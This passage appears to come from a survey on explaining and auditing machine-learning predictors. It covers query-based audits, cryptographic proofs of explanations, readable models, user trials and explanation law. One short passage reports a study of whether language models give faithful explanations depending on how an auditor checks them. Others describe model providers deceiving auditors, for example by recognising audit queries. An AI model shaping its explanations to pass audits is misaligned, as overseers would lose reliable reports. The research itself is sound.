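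*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim et al., 2026) supports this for explanations that assign one class to a whole region. It studies how many labelled examples are needed to estimate the average label in every region, which gives the local loss directly for such explanations. Its upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed depends on how many inputs can be chosen so that none lies in another's region, subject to conditions on how the predictor can label them. Many examples are therefore needed when there are many small, separate regions.

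These results don't cover SHAP, because it is unclear what region or rule a set of Shapley values defines. They also don't cover auditors who choose their own queries.

Passing the audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress. A rule based on property ownership could pass as an explanation of the bank's network, even though the network uses only years as a client. A provider could also shrink each region until it contains only the applicant. The loss would then be exactly zero, but the applicant would learn nothing beyond the decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* adds that explanations of very complex predictors can be just as uninformative even when the provider is cooperative.

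### What more access buys

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model.

| Auditor's access | What the auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases with explanations | How often the rules fail, if the regions are large | Rules that cover few people |
| Chosen queries | Any single explanation | Whether the provider answers auditors and customers alike |
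| The model's weights | Any input, without the provider knowing | Whether these are the weights in service |
| A cryptographic proof | That the stated explainer ran on the committed model | Whether the explainer is faithful |

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) point out in *XAudit* that an auditor who can choose queries can draw inputs from inside a region and count how often the rule holds, instead of waiting for two applicants to fall in the same region. With $n$ such inputs, the chance of misjudging the share for which the rule holds by $\Delta$ or more is at most $2e^{-2\Delta^2n}$. With $\Delta=0.05$, 738 queries are enough for 95% confidence, even for a region that holds one applicant in a billion. However, the inputs should be distributed like the real population within the region, and for a region that rare the auditor will probably have to invent them.

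Most of *XAudit* instead uses explanations as clues about the predictor. The auditor wants to know whether changing one feature alone, such as sex or postcode, ever changes the prediction. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If at least 1% of all such pairs get different predictions, about 300 random pairs are enough to find one with 95% probability.

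Some types of explanation help more than others. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would receive the other class. If the predictor is a weighted sum with a cut-off, one counterfactual shows which features it uses, because the shortest way to the cut-off changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Suppose the weights are 3 for income, 4 for savings and 0 for postcode, and an applicant's score is 2.5 too low. The closest input that would be approved has 0.3 more income, 0.4 more savings and the same postcode, so the predictor ignores postcode.

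In the worst case, anchors may not help, since a true rule can cover only inputs that teach the auditor nothing new about the weights. In experiments on census data with more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries as without them.

For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path from root to leaf as the explanation. With these explanations, it took 54 queries on average to discover that a 1,030-node tree predicting credit defaults used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. On a smaller tree for predicting income, it took 11 queries instead of 248.

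These savings assume a truthful provider. If the provider answers every query from a different model, no auditor can detect it from the answers, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries instead. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can verify them, but this can take more queries than ignoring them. Checking one anchor to within 0.05 takes 738 queries, whereas about 59 random pairs would reveal a feature that matters for 5% of pairs. When the provider is likely to lie, Yadav and colleagues recommend random testing over auditing with anchors.

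A provider may also recognise an auditor's queries and answer them differently. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements those searches returned. Their remedy makes the provider answer a larger set of queries without knowing which ones the auditor will use. They tested it on fairness audits, but a provider could spot invented applicants in a test of explanations just as easily.

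### Making a limited audit go further

The provider can do much of the computation if the auditor checks a random part of it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies this for statistics such as error rates. In a simple version, the auditor sends random inputs, the provider returns its results for all of them, and the auditor recomputes a few. Distinguishing two values of the statistic that differ by $g$ takes about $1/g^2$ inputs, but the auditor needs to evaluate only about $1/g$ of them. For $g=0.01$, this is on the order of 10,000 inputs and 100 evaluations by the auditor.

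Local loss is a statistic of this kind, although Couteau and colleagues don't apply their method to explanations. Their method would not make rare regions easier to audit, because they prove that the number of random inputs generally can't be reduced. If both sides can generate inputs from random numbers of their choice, the auditor needs only about $1/g$ of each.

The auditor also has to decide which features to check. If a regulator checks only the features that an explanation names, a bank has a reason to leave postcode out of its explanations. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that this incentive disappears if the auditor reserves a small part of the budget for checks that don't depend on what the explanation reports. Experiments with five language models were consistent with this, but the models followed the incentive reliably only when the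 researchers stated it explicitly.

An auditor who has the model's weights can run any query privately and, for small networks, prove which features are sufficient for a prediction. But weights don't replace data about people. Bressan and colleagues show that it can be impossible to learn the average label in each region even with complete knowledge of the predictor, because that average also depends on who falls in the region. Providers are also likely to resist handing over weights they regard as valuable property.

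### Proving that the explainer ran

Cryptography lets a provider keep the weights secret and still prove how it computed an explanation. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that does this for LIME. It relies on a commitment, a published string that fixes the weights without revealing them, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without disclosing its secret inputs. It works as follows:

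1. The bank commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number. It also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.
2. An applicant sends their details and a random number of their own.
3. The bank combines the two random numbers to generate the perturbed inputs, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
4. The bank runs the model and LIME, and returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof.
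5. The applicant checks the proof against the commitment.

The proof shows only that the coefficients are close enough to the best possible ones, because checking this takes less computation than repeating LIME's regression.

Yadav and colleagues measured running times on a server with 64 processors. For neural networks, a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes. They also tested BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby input with the other class and fits the weighted sum there. This avoids an empty explanation when all the perturbed inputs get the same prediction. The comparison below uses the same sampling method for standard LIME and BorderLIME.

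| Explainer | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |

These times are practical for a lender, but the networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 hidden units and between 14 and 23 input features. Each explanation used 300 perturbed inputs, and the proof has to cover the model's output for each one. Such a proof would take far more computation for a large language model.

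Two recent papers describe ways to prove a single run of a larger model, but neither proves anything about an explanation. *Sable* (2026) proves the exact output of a language model. Its proofs reveal internal values, so a provider that used it for a closed model would end up publishing that model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work by checking only one random path through the network, from an output back to the inputs.

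A valid proof from *ExpProof* shows that the bank used the committed model and ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful. A badly chosen width can make LIME miss a feature that matters, and the proof will still be valid. Committing to the width stops the bank from changing it for each applicant, but the bank could still commit to a width that hides a feature it doesn't want to reveal. A regulator should therefore set the width or require explanations at several widths.

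The proof also doesn't show how the bank trained the model. Yadav and colleagues note that ruling out a model built to produce innocent-looking explanations would require a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The model's owner can prove that they trained it correctly on a committed data set without revealing the data or the model.

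If a regulator is mainly concerned about discrimination, the provider can prove a model's fairness score directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer fairness from explanations. *FairZK* (2025) produces a zero-knowledge proof of such a score for a committed neural network, revealing the network's architecture but not its weights. The regulator must still decide whether the score measures the relevant kind of fairness.

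## Deciding whether a two-stage model is good enough for the use

A bank whose explainer passes its tests still has to decide whether to pair a complex predictor with an explainer at all. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, an organisation should use a readable model instead. Her argument has four steps:

1. An explainer that reproduced the predictor perfectly would make the predictor unnecessary, because people could use the explainer instead.
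2. Any other explainer is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the predictor 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. People who can't tell which ones have no reason to trust the explanations or the predictor.
3. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income, readable models usually predict about as well as complex ones.
4. The organisation should therefore use a readable model, which is its own explanation.

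The first step holds for a surrogate that covers every input. On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data, the extracted tree's accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points below its network's, so a hospital with both models should ask whether it needs the network. But the step fails for explanations of single decisions, because they can be correct and still leave out other cases. For example, a proof that an applicant's savings and years as a client guarantee approval is exactly right, but nobody could use it to decide about an applicant with no savings.

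The mismatches are easier to find than the second step implies. With 1,000 rejected applicants and 90% agreement, a bank that compared the two models' outputs would have to withhold 100 explanations. That is a serious failure if every applicant has a right to an explanation, but the bank knows which 100 are affected. The other 900 explanations are harder to vouch for, because two models can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin also makes this point, and it is the stronger part of her case.

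She also raises an objection that applies even to a perfect explainer. A score such as COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error ($1-0.99^{130}$), and for those forms the explainer will correctly explain a score computed from the wrong facts.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The third step is an empirical claim, and researchers on both sides have their own methods to defend. Rudin develops readable models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) that using only such models is often a severe limitation.

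Rudin draws partly on her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. A comparison on a fixed data set would not show this benefit.

The gap is larger on credit data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods of predicting loan defaults on 14 data sets. The table gives the AUC of three of them. CatBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees. TabPFN-3 is a neural network pretrained on other tables. It receives the bank's past loans together with the new applicants and needs no further training.

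| Condition | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 records | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

Logistic regression, the readable model, has an AUC 0.027 to 0.067 lower than the best method's. At the larger gap, TabPFN-3 correctly orders about seven more of every hundred pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter. When defaults are very rare, logistic regression beats CatBoost, so a complex model is not always more accurate.

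The ranking of the models also changes with the measure. Across the 14 data sets, logistic regression's average predicted default rate had a mean error of only 0.08 percentage points, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every one, by 1.42 points on average. Such underprediction matters little for ranking applicants, but a bank that used the raw predictions to set aside capital would set aside too little. Baesens and colleagues note that a separate calibration step can correct such errors.

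TabPFN-3 poses another problem for explainers because its output depends on the past loans supplied with the query. A different set of loans can change an applicant's score even when the applicant's own details stay the same. If LIME or SHAP perturbs only the applicant's features, it will describe the score for one fixed set of loans and won't show how those loans affect it.

Other readable models can do better than logistic regression. Additive models, which add up one curve per feature, can fit effects that a straight line misses. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, an additive model came within 0.017 of the complex predictors' average AUC. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small data sets.

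The measured gap therefore depends on which models count as readable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three complex models with three readable ones on seven data sets, using the $F_1$ score averaged over classes. If the readable models are logistic regression and ordinary decision trees, the better of the two scores 0.015 to 0.190 below the best complex model, with a median gap of 0.036. Adding XNNTab, a neural network that its developers class as fully interpretable, cuts the median gap to 0.015 and the largest to 0.064. The developers were testing their own method. The first set of figures is the relevant one for a reader who doesn't find the network readable.

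No single readable model is a safe choice for the comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. For numerical outputs, additive models and a method that searches for formulas usually did best. For yes-or-no outputs, there was no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a data set did not predict which method would do best. The study includes no complex models, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap between complex and readable models, but it does show that a builder who finds one readable classifier inaccurate needs to try others.

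Images and language differ from tabular data. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks designers can build some readability into such models without losing accuracy. For a bank's table of applicants, the third step of her argument is plausible but needs checking each time. She proposes a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well, and a weaker one that would make organisations report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Any builder can report this figure voluntarily, and without it nobody can judge how much accuracy the complex predictor adds.

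### Explanations as idealised models

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends explainers on different grounds. He accepts that a surrogate computes a different function from the predictor and sometimes gives a different output. He argues that these defects don't prevent it from giving significant understanding, because scientific models have them too.

His main example is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature. The model behind it treats molecules as if they did not attract one another, which is false. Its predictions are still roughly right under many conditions, and students who learn it come to understand something about gases. Fleisher names three benefits of such deliberate falsehoods, and argues that LIME has all of them:

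- They simplify. A person can follow a weighted sum but not a deep network.
- They flag what doesn't matter. The gas law sets molecular attraction to zero, and LIME gives unimportant features a weight of zero.
- They focus on one pattern. LIME ignores large changes to the input, because an applicant can more easily act on small ones.

The argument shows that an explainer can be useful without copying the predictor's computation. Whether a given explainer is useful depends on how well we understand the conditions in which it works, which we do for the gas law but not for most explainers. For example, in Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment, a badly chosen kernel width led LIME to give a feature that mattered a coefficient of zero.

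An explanation can also misdescribe the mechanism and still be right about which variable matters. The gas law misdescribes molecules, but it correctly predicts that heating a sealed container raises the pressure. The tree that uses property ownership has the wrong variable, so calling it an idealisation would not help an applicant who buys a flat because of it.

Fleisher's conditions are stricter than his conclusion might suggest. He wants people to judge explainers by the standards of scientific models, including how well they predict, and he concedes that current methods often give conflicting explanations. He also holds that when a lender gives low income as the reason for refusing a loan, low income must actually have driven the decision. His defence therefore answers the claim that explainers can never give understanding, but it doesn't resolve most of Rudin's practical worry.

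### Alternatives to a separate explainer

The simplest alternative is a readable model alone. Rudin's examples include a scoring system for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within three years of release. It adds a point for each of several facts, such as two or more earlier arrests or an age of 18 to 24, and subtracts one for an age of 40 or over. The published table of risks matches the formula

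$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-\text{score}}}.$$

A 22-year-old with exactly two earlier arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, scores 2, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 73.1%. A judge can check the addition and immediately see that the score does not account for the seriousness of the current charge.

Training such models is harder than training a complex one, because the algorithm has to search for a model that is both small and accurate. For rule lists and trees, Rudin writes the aim as minimising

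$$\text{share of training examples misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size of the model}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. One such algorithm, CORELS, found a three-rule list for predicting rearrest that uses only age, sex and earlier offences. Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data.

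Some questions about a readable model can't be answered by reading it. Leblanc points out that very different data sets can produce the same fitted line, so the line alone reveals little about the data. A readable model can also be unfair. If a bank publishes a scorecard that leaves out sex, but the other features together reveal it, only statistics on the outcomes will show the effect.

#### A decision list that hands over the hard cases

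Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, combine the two kinds of model differently. Their system first checks each applicant against a short list of rules. If the applicant matches a rule, that rule provides both the decision and the explanation. Otherwise, a black box makes the decision without an explanation.

The explanations are exact because the rules make the decisions they explain. With a method such as Anchors, the bank might tell one applicant that a salary of 15,000 was too low and then approve a similar applicant who earns 10,000. In the hybrid, everyone who reaches a rule and meets its condition gets the same decision. The full explanation includes the earlier conditions that the applicant didn't meet, unless all the rules lead to the same outcome, such as rejection. In that case, each rule is sufficient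 by itself.

To build the list, the algorithm repeatedly picks the rule with the fewest mistakes per person covered, among the rules that still cover enough people. After each pick, it removes the people that rule covers, and it continues until the list covers the share the builder asked for. Frost and colleagues prove that if the best possible list has $k$ rules, covers a share $c$ of the training data and is wrong for a share $b$ of the people it covers, the algorithm's list has at most $4k$ rules, covers at least $c/2$ of the data and is wrong for a share of at most $4b$ of the people it covers. If the best list has 5 rules, 80% coverage and 3% mistakes, the proof guarantees only that the algorithm's list has at most 20 rules, at least 40% coverage and at most 12% mistakes.

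In practice the method did much better than this. A selection of results from 13 data sets shows how much the coverage varies:

| Data set | Accuracy of black box | Accuracy of hybrid | Share decided by rules | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.821 | 0.819 | 12.4% | 1 |
| Diabetes | 0.759 | 0.756 | 62.6% | 4 |
| FICO | 0.723 | 0.721 | 98.4% | 28 |
| Bank | 0.899 | 0.898 | 99.1% | 9 |
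| Spam | 0.956 | 0.944 | 90.6% | 20 |

Accuracy fell by an average of about 0.003 across all 13 datasets. The loss is small by design, since Frost and colleagues kept adding rules only while the error on validation data stayed within 0.005 of the black box's. Coverage, the share of cases the rules decide, is more informative, and it averaged 68.6%. The rules decide nearly every case in the FICO and bank data, so the black box adds almost nothing there, but it still decides for seven in eight patients in the heart data.

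Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid is unsuitable where everyone must receive an explanation. A lender could still use it by sending each rejection that no rule covers to a loan officer, who would make the decision and explain it. Whether the lender can afford this depends on the share of rejected applicants the rules cover, which can be much lower than the share for all applicants.

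#### Language models with readable parts

For language, the main candidate is Steerling-8B, the model that Guide Labs trained with interpretability as a constraint. Its design extends the concept bottleneck, in which a network first estimates human-readable concepts and then predicts from those. A fixed list of concepts can't capture everything in a text, so the design adds a second channel for the remainder:

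$$x\;\rightarrow\;(c,u)\;\rightarrow\;y,$$

where $c$ holds the known concepts and $u$ the unlabelled rest. Each possible next word gets a score that is an exact sum of contributions from the two parts. To obtain the concepts, Madsen and colleagues built a pipeline that extracted over 33,000 of them from millions of documents and labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. A user can trace an output to concepts, input words or training data, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output.

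The sum is faithful by construction, but much of any single answer may come from the unlabelled channel, and a concept's label may not describe what the concept responds to. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models route more of each prediction through concepts and match the labels better, and that the loss in performance is small and doesn't grow with scale. They work for the company that makes the model and chose the metrics themselves, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

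### Finding faults in the predictor

None of these alternatives helps someone who already has a complex predictor. For them, whether an explainer is good enough depends on the use. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, separate how well a model predicts, how accurately an explanation describes it, and how relevant the explanation is to its audience. An engineer looking for bugs and a rejected applicant have different needs.

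An engineer who follows a false lead from an explainer loses some time, but a true lead can expose a serious flaw. LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, and a verbalizer led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that was using the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. She grants that either an explainer or an interpretable model would have revealed this.

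These successes are easy to recognise in hindsight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained image models to rely on planted artefacts, then tried feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation. The methods were ineffective in this case, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use.

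A heat map shows where in an image something matters, so it is poorly suited to showing the effect of a property like blur, which has no particular location. A heat map can also look the same whatever the model predicts. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog where the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly identical. A builder should therefore check the maps for wrong classes too, since a sensible map for the right class may only trace the object's edges.

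*Pando*, the later test with hidden decision rules, made the explainers' task easier by limiting the possible causes to ten named fields, but the best internal tool still helped only a little. A normal-looking explanation is poor evidence that the predictor has no faults, though a suspicious one is a good reason to investigate.

### Helping people decide

An explanation meant to help a doctor or loan officer has to improve their decisions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes tests with people doing the real task, tests with people doing a simpler task, and tests that use a numerical measure instead of people. Fidelity and removal scores belong to the last group, so they can't establish whether an explanation improves decisions.

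In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, and the explanations were heat maps over chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

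| Help received | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have helped most with the biased models, where they could have warned clinicians that the predictions relied on irrelevant parts of the image. They recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and that gain could be due to chance.

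Readable models don't necessarily solve this problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better but followed its estimates no more closely. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

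Another experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was right. This can look like an improvement. Suppose a predictor is right in a share $p$ of yes-or-no cases, and that people accept a share $a$ of its answers, right and wrong alike. Their accuracy is

$$pa+(1-p)(1-a).$$

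If the predictor is right 80% of the time ($p=0.8$), raising users' acceptance of its predictions from 70% to 80% raises their accuracy from 62% to 68%, even if the explanations don't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. When the predictor is wrong, their accuracy falls from 30% to 20%. A trial should therefore report results separately for right and wrong predictions, and include a group that receives predictions without explanations.

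### Giving the affected person a reason

A rejected applicant can't run a trial and may have only the explanation to rely on. Rudin wrote in 2018 that it was unclear whether European data-protection law required an explanation to be accurate. The EU's Court of Justice has since answered much of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). In that case, a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and she asked how the assessment had worked.

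The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step would not meet that requirement. The company might meet it by telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

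The word "actually" is a problem for surrogates, because a surrogate's rules are not the procedure that produced the decision. The court didn't rule on surrogates, so a lender might still argue that a close approximation conveys the principles. It would be safer to change the applicant's income or savings, rerun the deployed predictor and report the result, and this fits the court's suggestion. The explainer can be used to choose which features to change.

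Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly harms someone, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A list of SHAP values alone could not meet this requirement, since it doesn't show how the loan officer used the score. The Act takes effect in stages, so a lender needs to check when this duty starts to apply to its system.

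In the United States, Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, either automatically or on request. Stating that the applicant fell short of the required score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the network uses only years as a client, a tree that gives property ownership as a reason would fail this requirement, however high its fidelity.

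The commentary also suggests how to pick the reasons from a credit score. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or below the average of all applicants. Take a scorecard with two factors:

| | Income points | Savings points |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 20 | 10 |
| Average of those who only just qualified | 35 | 15 |
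| Average of all applicants | 25 | 30 |

Compared with applicants who only just qualified, the main shortfall is income, at 15 points against 5. Compared with all applicants, the main shortfall is savings, at 20 points against 5. For an additive model, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the comparison group as the baseline. On a scorecard both results are exact, and the lender only has to state which comparison group it used. A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender must first show that its attributions reflect the factors the network used.

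### Learning about the world

Scientists also use explainers to learn how a disease or a climate process works from a model that predicts it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even if the predictor is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Reliability means that the predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the predictor. Neither guarantees that the predictor reaches its answer the way nature produces the outcome.

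Suppose a network predicts storms from a barometer. The explanation that it relies on the needle's position is correct, and moving the needle changes the prediction. But moving the needle won't cause a storm. Changing an input and rerunning the network can expose a wrong explanation of its predictions, but it can't show what causes storms. A more detailed explanation, down to the network's individual circuits, would still describe only the network.

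Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest how the phenomenon might work, provided that scientists also have some outside reason to take the suggestion seriously, such as an established theory, similar findings in a system they already understand, or a way to test it. To claim that it does work that way, scientists need evidence about the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin's argument is about opaque models, but it also applies to readable ones. A logistic regression that predicts storms from barometer readings would have a clear coefficient even though barometers don't cause storms.

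### Minimum evidence for each use

The evidence below is the minimum for each use, once the explainer has passed the basic tests of fidelity and removal where they apply. If the provider supplies the explanations and has a reason to mislead, an independent party also needs access to the predictor.

| Use | Kind of faithfulness needed | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Leads that are right often enough to repay checking | A blind test with planted faults and with a clean predictor, and separate confirmation of every lead |
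| Helping an expert decide | Right about what the output depends on, above all when the predictor is wrong | A randomised trial on the real task, with and without explanations, reporting right and wrong predictions separately |
| Giving a person the reason for a decision | Right about the factors the deployed predictor used in that case | Reruns of the deployed predictor with the named factors changed, and a check against the wording of the law |
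| Advising a person what to change | Right about the effect of that particular change | A rerun of the deployed predictor with the proposed change made |
| Learning how the predictor computes an answer | Right about the internal computation as well as the output | Access to activations or weights, and interventions compared with the same change made to unrelated activations |
| Learning about the world | Right about the predictor, which must itself be reliable | An experiment or other independent evidence on the phenomenon itself |
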